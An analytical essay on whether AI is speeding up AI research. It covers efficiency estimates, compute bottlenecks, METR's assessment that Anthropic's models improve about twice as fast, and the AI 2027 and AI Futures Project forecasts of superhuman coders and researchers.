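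Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect fast progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but not an explosion. They appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

times as fast. If AI makes half of the work 100 times as fast, the whole goes only about twice as fast, because people still have to do the other half at the old speed. If AI speeds up 95% of the work by the same factor, the whole goes about 17 times as fast. The two sides could therefore agree about what agents can and can't do and still expect very different results, depending on how much of research they think requires human judgement.

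Anthropic estimates that setting the direction makes up less than 10% of the work. That seems low for the present, since it also estimates that Claude led only 26% of its research and development in August, and people were still closely involved in most of the rest. But Amdahl's law can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If experiments become cheap, a researcher can run ten of them instead of thinking hard about which one to run, so execution can partly replace judgement. This helps less when experiments are expensive, and the largest training runs are far too expensive to repeat ten times.

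METR's November assessment found that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before, and Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. This is consistent with the failures in the shadow evaluations, because Anthropic's researchers could pick the questions and throw out bad results, while the agents with the unpublished papers had to do both themselves. A company can't leave research to agents with poor judgement, but that poor judgement slows the company down only when its people can no longer keep up with the decisions the agents leave to them.

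## The pace of AI progress and compute efficiency

If AI speeds up research, the resulting models should improve faster. Measuring the pace of improvement avoids several problems with the other study designs, since nobody has to give up AI, guess how long a task would have taken without it, or decide what a line of code is worth. It also covers everything AI does for a company, including work that agents do on their own. But models also improve faster when a company hires faster or buys more chips, so a faster pace isn't enough to show that AI caused it.

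### How to estimate algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency reflects the part of AI progress that comes from better methods rather than larger training runs. Researchers measure it by picking a level of performance and tracking how much computation is needed to reach it each year. If reaching that level took 10^25 operations last year and takes a quarter of that now, efficiency has risen fourfold.

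Companies rarely train new models to match old ones, so researchers usually have to estimate how much computation the old methods would have needed to match the new models. Suppose that, with a fixed set of methods, every tenfold increase in computation adds 10 points to a model's score on some index. One model scores 140, and another trained a year later with the same amount of computation scores 148. Gaining those 8 points with the old methods would have taken 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times the computation. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of about 6.3 in a year.

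*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about sixfold a year. This is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. At that rate, the computation needed halves every four to five months, and a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year.

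Estimates of compute efficiency growth depend on knowing how much compute went into each model, which companies often keep secret. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that public estimates of the compute used for Anthropic's models have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate compute the most for the newest models, they also underestimate how fast efficiency is growing.

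### Gains that depend on scale

Some methods improve efficiency more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A "mixture of experts" model, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model in a training run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A company that adopts the method while its runs are small and measures the gain after they have grown will find a factor of 4, although most of this gain came from making the runs larger.

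The distinction matters for forecasts in which AI keeps improving itself on a fixed stock of chips. Whether this self-improvement speeds up or gradually stops depends on how much efficiency grows for a given growth in research inputs. Forecasters estimate this relationship from a period when training runs kept growing. If many of the past efficiency gains relied on larger training runs, progress on fixed chips would be slower than the forecasts imply.

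Davidson accepts this argument but thinks the correction is small, because companies probably compare each new model with a recent one. In a second invented example, a company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. It calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the efficiency gain is 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, the company could train another model with the 2026 methods but only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5 times.

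Growth rates depend on the logarithms of these factors. The logarithms are 1.20 and 0.92, so the correction lowers the growth rate by about a quarter. In the mixture-of-experts example, where training runs grew enormously between the discovery and the measurement, the same correction would lower it by 93%. Davidson guesses that rumoured efficiency gains of tenfold a year come from the first of the company's two calculations. Frequent measurement reduces the bias, but by how much depends on data that only the companies have, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

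### What drove recent progress

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable in the world when they came out. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers need a lot of compute to find better methods, even if the final training run is modest.

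Outside figures give a less extreme split between methods and compute. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year. If training runs grew that fast while efficiency rose sixfold, together they would equal an 18-fold increase in computation. Methods would account for 62% of the growth (ln 6 / ln 18), close to the two thirds that Greenblatt assumes. If training runs grew only 1.5-fold a year, methods' share would be 82%.

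This share affects how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of progress. Better methods have to make up for the part of progress that does not speed up. If methods are responsible for a share s of progress, doubling the total requires them to improve

(1 + s) / s

times as fast. The factor is 3 if s is one half, 2.5 if it is two thirds and about 2.2 if it is 82%. Cotra reasons that a doubling probably requires methods to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which corresponds to a share between one half and two thirds. If Kaplan is right that methods dominate, the required factor is closer to 2, and the gain in labour behind a doubling is smaller than Cotra's estimate.

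### Why research speeds up less than researchers do

Someone who can write an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for it to run. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which Kwa also uses, research speed is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45. With compute fixed, 1% more labour therefore raises research speed by only about 0.55%. Kwa's simplest model gives a researcher uplift of 2.83 for eight times as much code, which translates to a research speedup of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling research speed requires an uplift of about 3.5.

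The formula can therefore reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, while Kwa thought coding agents had more than doubled what its researchers could produce. Anthropic didn't explain its method, but Kwa thinks the two estimates were probably of different quantities.

Extra compute doesn't count towards the research speedup, but it makes research faster. Threefold annual growth in compute multiplies research speed by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year. In Kwa's example, compute grows eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.52. Research then goes 5.1 times as fast, although AI is responsible for only a factor of 2. A safety team trying to keep up with the research would face the full 5.1-fold increase.

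### How tight is the compute bottleneck?

Greenblatt's formula has no ceiling. If labour became a million times as productive, research would go about 2,000 times as fast on the same chips, which is hard to believe. Compute would become more of a bottleneck if plentiful labour were a poor replacement for it, and less of one if labour were a good replacement. We can describe both cases with the elasticity of substitution, σ, that Kwa used for code. With compute fixed and labour multiplied by L,

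research speed = [0.55 × L^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.45]^(σ/(σ−1))

As σ approaches 1, this becomes Greenblatt's formula.

| Increase in labour | Tight bottleneck (σ = 0.5) | Greenblatt's formula (σ = 1) | Loose bottleneck (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.83 times | 1.55 | 1.77 | 1.89 |
| 12 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 100 times | 2.2 | 12.6 | 35 |
| Labour needed to double research speed | 11 times | 3.5 times | 3.1 times |

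In the tight case, research can go at most 2.2 times as fast (1/0.45), however good AI becomes, unless the company gets more chips. The other two cases have no limit. But at an uplift of 2.83, all three give similar results, so a company at that level could not easily tell which case it was in.

One reason to expect compute to be a tight bottleneck is that some efficiency gains depend on scale. A method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run may be hard to distinguish from noise, and some methods that help large models make small ones worse. Researchers then have to test ideas in large runs, and a run of 10^25 operations uses 100,000 times as much compute as one of 10^20. Thinking faster does not reduce the compute those runs need. Erdil argues against a runaway loop on the grounds that testing ideas requires chips, and his objection is stronger if useful tests have to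 be large.

People with more time can use their chips better. They can find bugs before starting an experiment, stop a failing one early, and choose more carefully which experiments to run. Better algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments need. If efficiency rises sixfold, a test that needs a model of a certain quality takes a sixth of the computation, so the same chips can run six times as many of these tests. This helps less if researchers always want to test on the best model they can build.

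METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. This finding is evidence against a ceiling close to the current speed, but it provides little evidence about what would happen with a hundred times the labour, where the three cases differ most. Staff polls gave an average uplift of 12 times. A gain that large with only about a twofold rise in speed would suggest a tight bottleneck, but the polls are far too informal to support that conclusion.

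### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR examined the pace of AI progress from inside Anthropic. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but it supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

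The team had the unreleased models' benchmark scores and the dates when most employees could start using them. It neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves, as Brinsa explains. The dates matter because a model can help with research for months before its public release, and some models are never released.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines internal and public benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

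| Estimate | Capability growth rate, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The overall judgement also draws on evidence METR could not publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. It covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade.

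The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it includes only the error in each model's score. The wider range comes mostly from different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. For example, suppose that three models, released a year apart, solve 50%, 75% and 95% of the tasks. If difficulty is spread evenly, the steps are 25 and 20 points, so progress has slowed. If difficulty follows a bell curve, with few very easy or very hard tasks, the second step is about 1.4 times as large as the first. If it follows a logistic curve, which is similar but has more extreme tasks, the second step is about 1.7 times as large.

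METR said that most of its alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the data cannot show which is right. All of them gave some acceleration, which is somewhat reassuring, but the estimates range from a 10% rise, which would hardly be worth noticing, to 2.9 times the earlier rate, which would be alarming.

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make the later rise look too steep and the main estimate too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

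Even a doubling surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, partly because Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its description of Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier.

### A jump or a lasting change?

A company can improve its scores suddenly by training an unusually large model, even if its research has not sped up. Someone who draws a single steep line through such a jump will mistake it for a faster trend.

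Claude Mythos Preview's apparent jump in benchmark scores did not carry over to Claude Opus 4.7, a later model. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a 2026 analysis of Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's figures. Scores on the company's index had risen about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it, but Opus 4.7 was only one point above it, within the margin of error. If faster research had been the whole explanation for the jump, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too.

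With so few models, the result also depended heavily on where the analyst let the slope change. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found that moving this point by one model changed the estimated acceleration from 1.86 to 4.28 times.

The later models made a one-time jump less plausible. Mowshowitz thinks a jump with no change in slope could still explain the public models alone, but not the unreleased ones. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

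A mixture of the two is still possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's chart under different assumptions. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. The factor is 1.69 if the faster slope starts ten weeks after employees first got the model, which gives them time to learn to use it and lets new training runs finish. On this reading, dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the earlier rate only recently. The scores are too noisy to rule out either this or a single straight line, but the difference matters for what comes next, because a rate that rose during the year may still be rising.

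### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If training compute grows by the same factor every year, it adds about the same amount to the index every year, so steady growth cannot explain why the scores began to rise faster. Compute growth would also have had to speed up, and METR had the internal records to check whether it did. Kaplan's later statement that most of the year's Claude models used fewer than 10^26 operations fits this conclusion.

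METR's finding rules out faster growth in training compute but not other explanations, such as compute for experiments, so it is compatible with Tadepalli's argument that research compute explains much of the acceleration. dprkay also wonders whether METR's statement applies only to the change in slope. If so, a larger training run could still explain part of a jump at Mythos Preview.

Hiring is another possible explanation for the acceleration. One of the researchers METR quotes called it the biggest factor, and another called it one of the two biggest. As with training compute, steady hiring would support steady progress, so hiring explains an acceleration only if the research staff grew unusually fast or the new people were unusually good.

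METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of it by October 2026. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace doubled, it would have been 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's added contribution, so that contribution made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). If the pace instead rose to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, the speedup from AI would be 1.2 or 2.1. If the pace doubled but AI's share of the increase was half, the speedup would be 1.3. All of these figures leave out any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

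A rival explanation is that Anthropic was late to an improvement that OpenAI had made in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that companies started to rely on reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak then to be the cause. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this speedup came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models began to improve faster, by a similar factor, only in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, perhaps because of large-scale reasoning training in both cases.

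This explanation would account for why METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included all developers, because OpenAI's faster progress would already have been part of the earlier rate. It also shows that a doubling can happen without much help from AI. But it fits the start of Anthropic's acceleration better than its continuation, and METR already allows for other causes in late 2025. Anthropic had also released reasoning models well before then, so the explanation holds only if Anthropic was slow to train them at large scale.

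One way to distinguish the explanations is to see whether Anthropic's pace keeps rising. If Anthropic was catching up on a new kind of training, its pace should level off, or fall once the easy gains run out. If AI is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the models get better. Cotra notes that AI's help would have to grow just to keep the current pace, since the easy ideas run out sooner.

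*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes METR's view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might change soon. The acceleration therefore seems to come mostly from people getting more done with AI, which agrees with the finding that agents handle engineering much better than whole research projects.

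### What the redactions hide

According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment includes key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress. Those estimates would be especially useful here because they could show whether methods had begun to improve faster, without relying on a mixed index of benchmarks.

Readers can therefore partly examine the evidence for a faster pace, but they have to take the 80% largely on trust. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Publishing everything would let outsiders test the conclusion but probably wouldn't settle it.

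METR disclosed other limits on its independence. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. It is hard to say whether these pressures would raise or lower the main estimate, since a finding of rapid progress might please investors and worry regulators.

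Anthropic did not immediately answer the Associated Press's questions about the report. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, later agreed with much of the assessment but thought it was hard to measure AI's contribution exactly. McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

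A company that says AI progress should slow down can reasonably worry about helping competitors, but an estimate of how much efficiency has grown helps them far less than a description of the methods behind the growth. OpenAI had also shown that a company could publish some sensitive measurements, and Anthropic followed its example a month after the assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

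### A growth rate made of benchmark scores

METR's index is made up of benchmarks, so it shares their weaknesses. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. If reinforcement learning has improved models mainly at tasks a program can grade, the index could rise twice as fast while the models' usefulness rises more slowly. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes scores least reliable for the newest models, and these determine the recent growth rate.

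In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which every point represents the same amount of change. Without equal steps, "twice as fast" has meaning only relative to the index. dprkay suggests that the index may tend to produce straight lines because people write new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do.

This objection is right about the number but goes too far if it means there may have been no acceleration. Both growth rates come from the same index, so a flaw that affected every year equally would not create a difference between them. The flaw would have to have changed around October 2025. That could have happened, for example if Anthropic began to train more directly for the tasks in its index, but it is a narrower claim than that the index is imperfect. Ho and colleagues also found that their method can detect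 rapid accelerations if its assumptions about the benchmarks hold.

Algorithmic efficiency has better units, since a factor of two in computation means the same thing every year. But researchers still need to know when two models perform equally well, and they often use benchmarks to decide, so an error in the index carries over into the efficiency estimate. In the example where tenfold computation was worth 10 points, a 2-point error in the newer model's score would change the estimated efficiency gain from 6.3 times to about 4 or 10 times, depending on the direction of the error.

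One alternative is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Better models compress text more and have lower loss. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and that each wait at a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply.

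Loss doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, and models can't saturate it the way they saturate a fixed exam. Researchers can also use it to study efficiency by comparing the loss of two models that used the same amount of compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who says that efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research, so a measure of compute alone would miss much of it.

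However, loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could build much better research agents while its models' loss stayed the same. For the same reason, loss can help test nostalgebraist's explanation. If Anthropic's acceleration came only from reinforcement learning, its models' loss at a given amount of training compute should have kept falling at the old rate after October 2025.

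## Models that forecast research speed from benchmark trends

METR's assessment covers one company up to October 2026. Forecasters have to extrapolate to estimate how fast research will go after that, and the best-known forecasts start from benchmark trends. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its coding in early 2027 and builds superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all mental work) by the end of that year.

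AI 2027 gives its fictional company OpenBrain a research multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's search for better methods. The multiplier excludes progress from larger training runs. It reaches 1.9 at the end of 2026 and rises to 3 with OpenBrain's next model.

### From a time horizon to a research speedup

The group supported the scenario with a separate forecasting model. The simpler of its two versions works in four steps:

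1. Extend the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that models can complete.
2. Choose the horizon at which a model counts as a superhuman coder, which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.
3. Estimate how much AI speeds up research at each level of ability between today's models and the superhuman coder.
4. Feed the speedup back in. Faster research produces longer horizons sooner, and these speed up research again.

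The gap between test scores and real work casts doubt on an assumption behind each step. Extending the trend assumes that models that improve on METR's tasks, which are mostly tidy and self-contained, also improve at the work done inside an AI company. The horizon chosen to mark a superhuman coder then has to allow for the difference between test tasks and real ones. If a model can do month-long test tasks but only day-long real ones, a one-month horizon doesn't make it a superhuman coder.

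For the third step, the group assumed that a model halfway to the superhuman coder would give half the speedup on a logarithmic scale. If a superhuman coder made research 4 times as fast, a model halfway there would make it twice as fast (√4). But the real speedup could stay near 1 for much longer if people have to check and repair everything the model writes. The last step magnifies any error, because a speedup that is too high also brings forward every later model.

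### The 2025 revision

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts when there will be an automated coder that could replace a company's entire coding staff. It then estimates how long AI will take to match the best human researchers at research taste, which includes choosing directions and learning from experiments. The model also accounts for the compute that experiments need. Thousands of details could affect the forecast, and the group admits that only some of the model's numbers come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

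With typical settings, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one puts it in December 2031. The group divided the five-year difference as follows:

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows | About 1 year later |
| Less speedup from AI before the superhuman coder | About 2 years later |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year later |
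| Experiments need compute as well as labour | About 1 year later |

Most of the delay therefore came from fixing the model rather than from new evidence about AI. A bug in the third step had made the speedup from intermediate models too large. The old model also ignored diminishing returns by assuming that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever.

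Suppose instead that each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, and that a company's research effort grows by half each year. Efficiency then doubles once a year. If AI permanently doubles the research effort, efficiency doubles about 1.7 times in the first year, 1.4 times in the second and 1.2 times in the third, and the rate keeps falling towards one doubling a year. To sustain the faster pace, AI has to multiply research effort by a growing amount.

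This also matters after AI has taken over research entirely. In the new model's typical case, if only research taste improved, each doubling of the research speedup would take 20% longer than the one before, so progress would gradually slow unless the company added compute. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster instead. The result depends on how fast AI's taste improves, which the group estimated from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. That may be a poor guide, since agents have done much worse at judging their own research than at tasks where they can score their results.

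### How much depends on the curve

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the new model for its complexity. The model has 33 parameters, and changing one can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less or more time than the last.

For example, suppose the horizon is now 12 hours and the next doubling takes four months. The table shows how many months it would take the horizon to reach various lengths, counting a year of work as 2,000 hours.

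| Horizon needed | Each doubling 10% quicker | Every doubling 4 months | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| One year of work | 22 | 30 | 41 |
| 100 years of work | 31 | 56 | 112 |

The choice of curve barely affects the forecast date for automating coding if a one-month horizon is enough, but moves it by almost seven years if a 100-year horizon is needed. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, has asked whether a month would be enough or 100 years would be needed, so the group considers this whole range possible. Measurements of past horizons are too noisy to detect a 10% change from one doubling to the next, so they can't show which curve is right.

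The group prefers a faster-than-exponential curve because it expects AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite. That is a reasonable argument about where the curve ends, but it doesn't establish when growth becomes faster than exponential. Kokotajlo also tried a steady exponential, which delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent models moved the prediction to 2030.

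The blogger titotal had earlier objected to the curves in the original *AI 2027* forecast and to a graph that did not match the model's typical results. The AI Futures Project agreed that the graph was wrong. Its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* adds that some of titotal's points were useful in building the replacement model.

METR's alternative model has eight parameters and forecasts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. METR grants that a detailed model can be more accurate, but it is also harder to understand and easier to fit to noise. A simple model still depends on assumptions, but they are easier to see.

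### Benchmark tasks and real tasks

The other main criticism is that the forecasts use test tasks that are cleaner than real ones. Naam compares the 80% horizons in *AI 2027* with those implied by records of real work, and finds the scenario's figures 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. Tasks that no model could complete may explain part of the gap, as with Naam's similar comparison for METR's chart.

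A large gap wouldn't necessarily make the forecast wrong. A factor of 111 is just under seven doublings, so if horizons on real tasks also double every four months, they are a little over two years behind. A growing gap would be much worse for the forecast, and Naam finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario predicts. But four months is a short period, and the mix of work people give to agents can change in that time.

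The AI Futures Project had already accepted part of this criticism. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to predict when an automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those companies' software engineers. They give coding uplift the most weight.

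Their simplest version assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The time left is then

5 months × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. If the uplift in August was really 1.2, the date moves back by only a year. The doubling time matters more. At ten months instead of five, the automated coder arrives in early 2030.

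Coding uplift is closer than a test score to what we want to know, but its doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's staff surveys. The reported uplift rose from 1.25 in September 2025, among heavy users of Claude Code, to 4 the next spring, in a different sample. Even constant exaggeration could distort the trend, although the August update argues that only growing exaggeration would. The trend is in uplift minus 1, which is very sensitive to error when uplift is low. If the answers are accurate, uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If everybody overstated their speed by a factor of 1.2, the true uplifts were about 1.04 and 3.33, and uplift minus 1 rose 56-fold.

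Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the three methods share the rest of the model, and the same people chose the numbers for each. They acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views. They also disagreed about when the automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10% chance that it comes after October 2070.

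### What AI 2027 got right and wrong

*AI 2027* made specific predictions that people can check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026, AI Futures Project had raised this to 70–90%. These totals depend on the weighting. The 65% is an average over categories, while a plain average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, partly because seven of them were about compute.

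| Quantity | Type | *AI 2027* | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | Benchmark | 85% | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon in 2025 | Benchmark | Central trajectory | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | Effect in the world | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | Effect in the world | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | Effect in the world | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
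| Research speedup, late 2026 | Effect in the world | 1.9 | About 2 to 2.4, inferred from METR's estimate |

The time horizon was on schedule only when compared with the model's central trajectory. It grew at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the faulty graph that the group had first shared.

The scenario's benchmark forecasts were not consistently more or less accurate than its forecasts of real-world effects. The AI Futures Project considers its forecast of how prominent AI would be in the public's mind its biggest error. It also said later that its estimate of the speedup in early 2025, made before METR's first trial came out, was too high. Its revised estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

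The last row of the table draws on *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's November assessment that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. The scenario's figure of 1.9 covers only the improvement of methods. If methods account for half to two thirds of progress, an overall figure of 1.7 means they were improving about 2 to 2.4 times as fast. By the group's calculation, reality was five months ahead of the scenario.

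This surprised the group. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November. The original forecast, with its bug and without diminishing returns, came closer to METR's figure than the corrected one. That could be luck, if its two errors cancelled out. It could also mean that the corrected model underestimates how much AI helps before it can do the whole job. In November, Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no strong conclusion.

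### Forecasting from the measured speedup

In November the group used the same model but kept only the simulations that showed a speedup of about 1.7. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The date is later if the simulations must also match a speedup of 1.2 in May, because the speedup then grows more slowly.

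This method improves on guessing research speed from benchmarks because it uses evidence about research speed itself. But its forecast comes from simulations that the group had considered very unlikely, and if the model has a flaw that no setting can fix, simulations that match the current figure may still be wrong about the future. METR's estimate is also uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if AI's contribution was only about 1.2.

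The group therefore compared the result with simpler extrapolations. Extending the recent growth in research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its work Claude leads gives late 2027. Extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. All the members who took part now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

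Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's finding concerns only AI research. A system that excels at AI research could still lack data about other kinds of work, and METR's assessment contains no evidence on whether it would. Tadepalli also thinks that extra compute for experiments probably drove part of the acceleration. The first objection does not affect the forecast for AI researchers, but the second would weaken both forecasts.

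Cotra shows that the forecast depends heavily on whether the acceleration compounds. If it does, naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year. But one doubling in pace is very little evidence about the next, so the extrapolation is more useful as a reason to keep measuring than as a prediction.

### The wider record of forecasts

Like the AI Futures Project, many other forecasters were surprised by recent AI progress. In October 2026, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

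| Quantity | Type | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | Benchmark | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Benchmark | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Benchmark | Most people: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Effect in the world | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
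| Work tasks done with AI's help | Effect in the world | Most people: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | Effect in the world | Most people: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd's two forecasts in the table were too low because he placed them between the slow trend from before 2024 and the faster one that followed, and the faster trend continued. Most other forecasters expected slower progress than he did, so their errors on those benchmarks were larger.

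The timing of the scoring exaggerates the pattern somewhat. In October 2026 we can already tell that a forecast for the end of the year was too low, but not that it was too high. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may still prove too optimistic.

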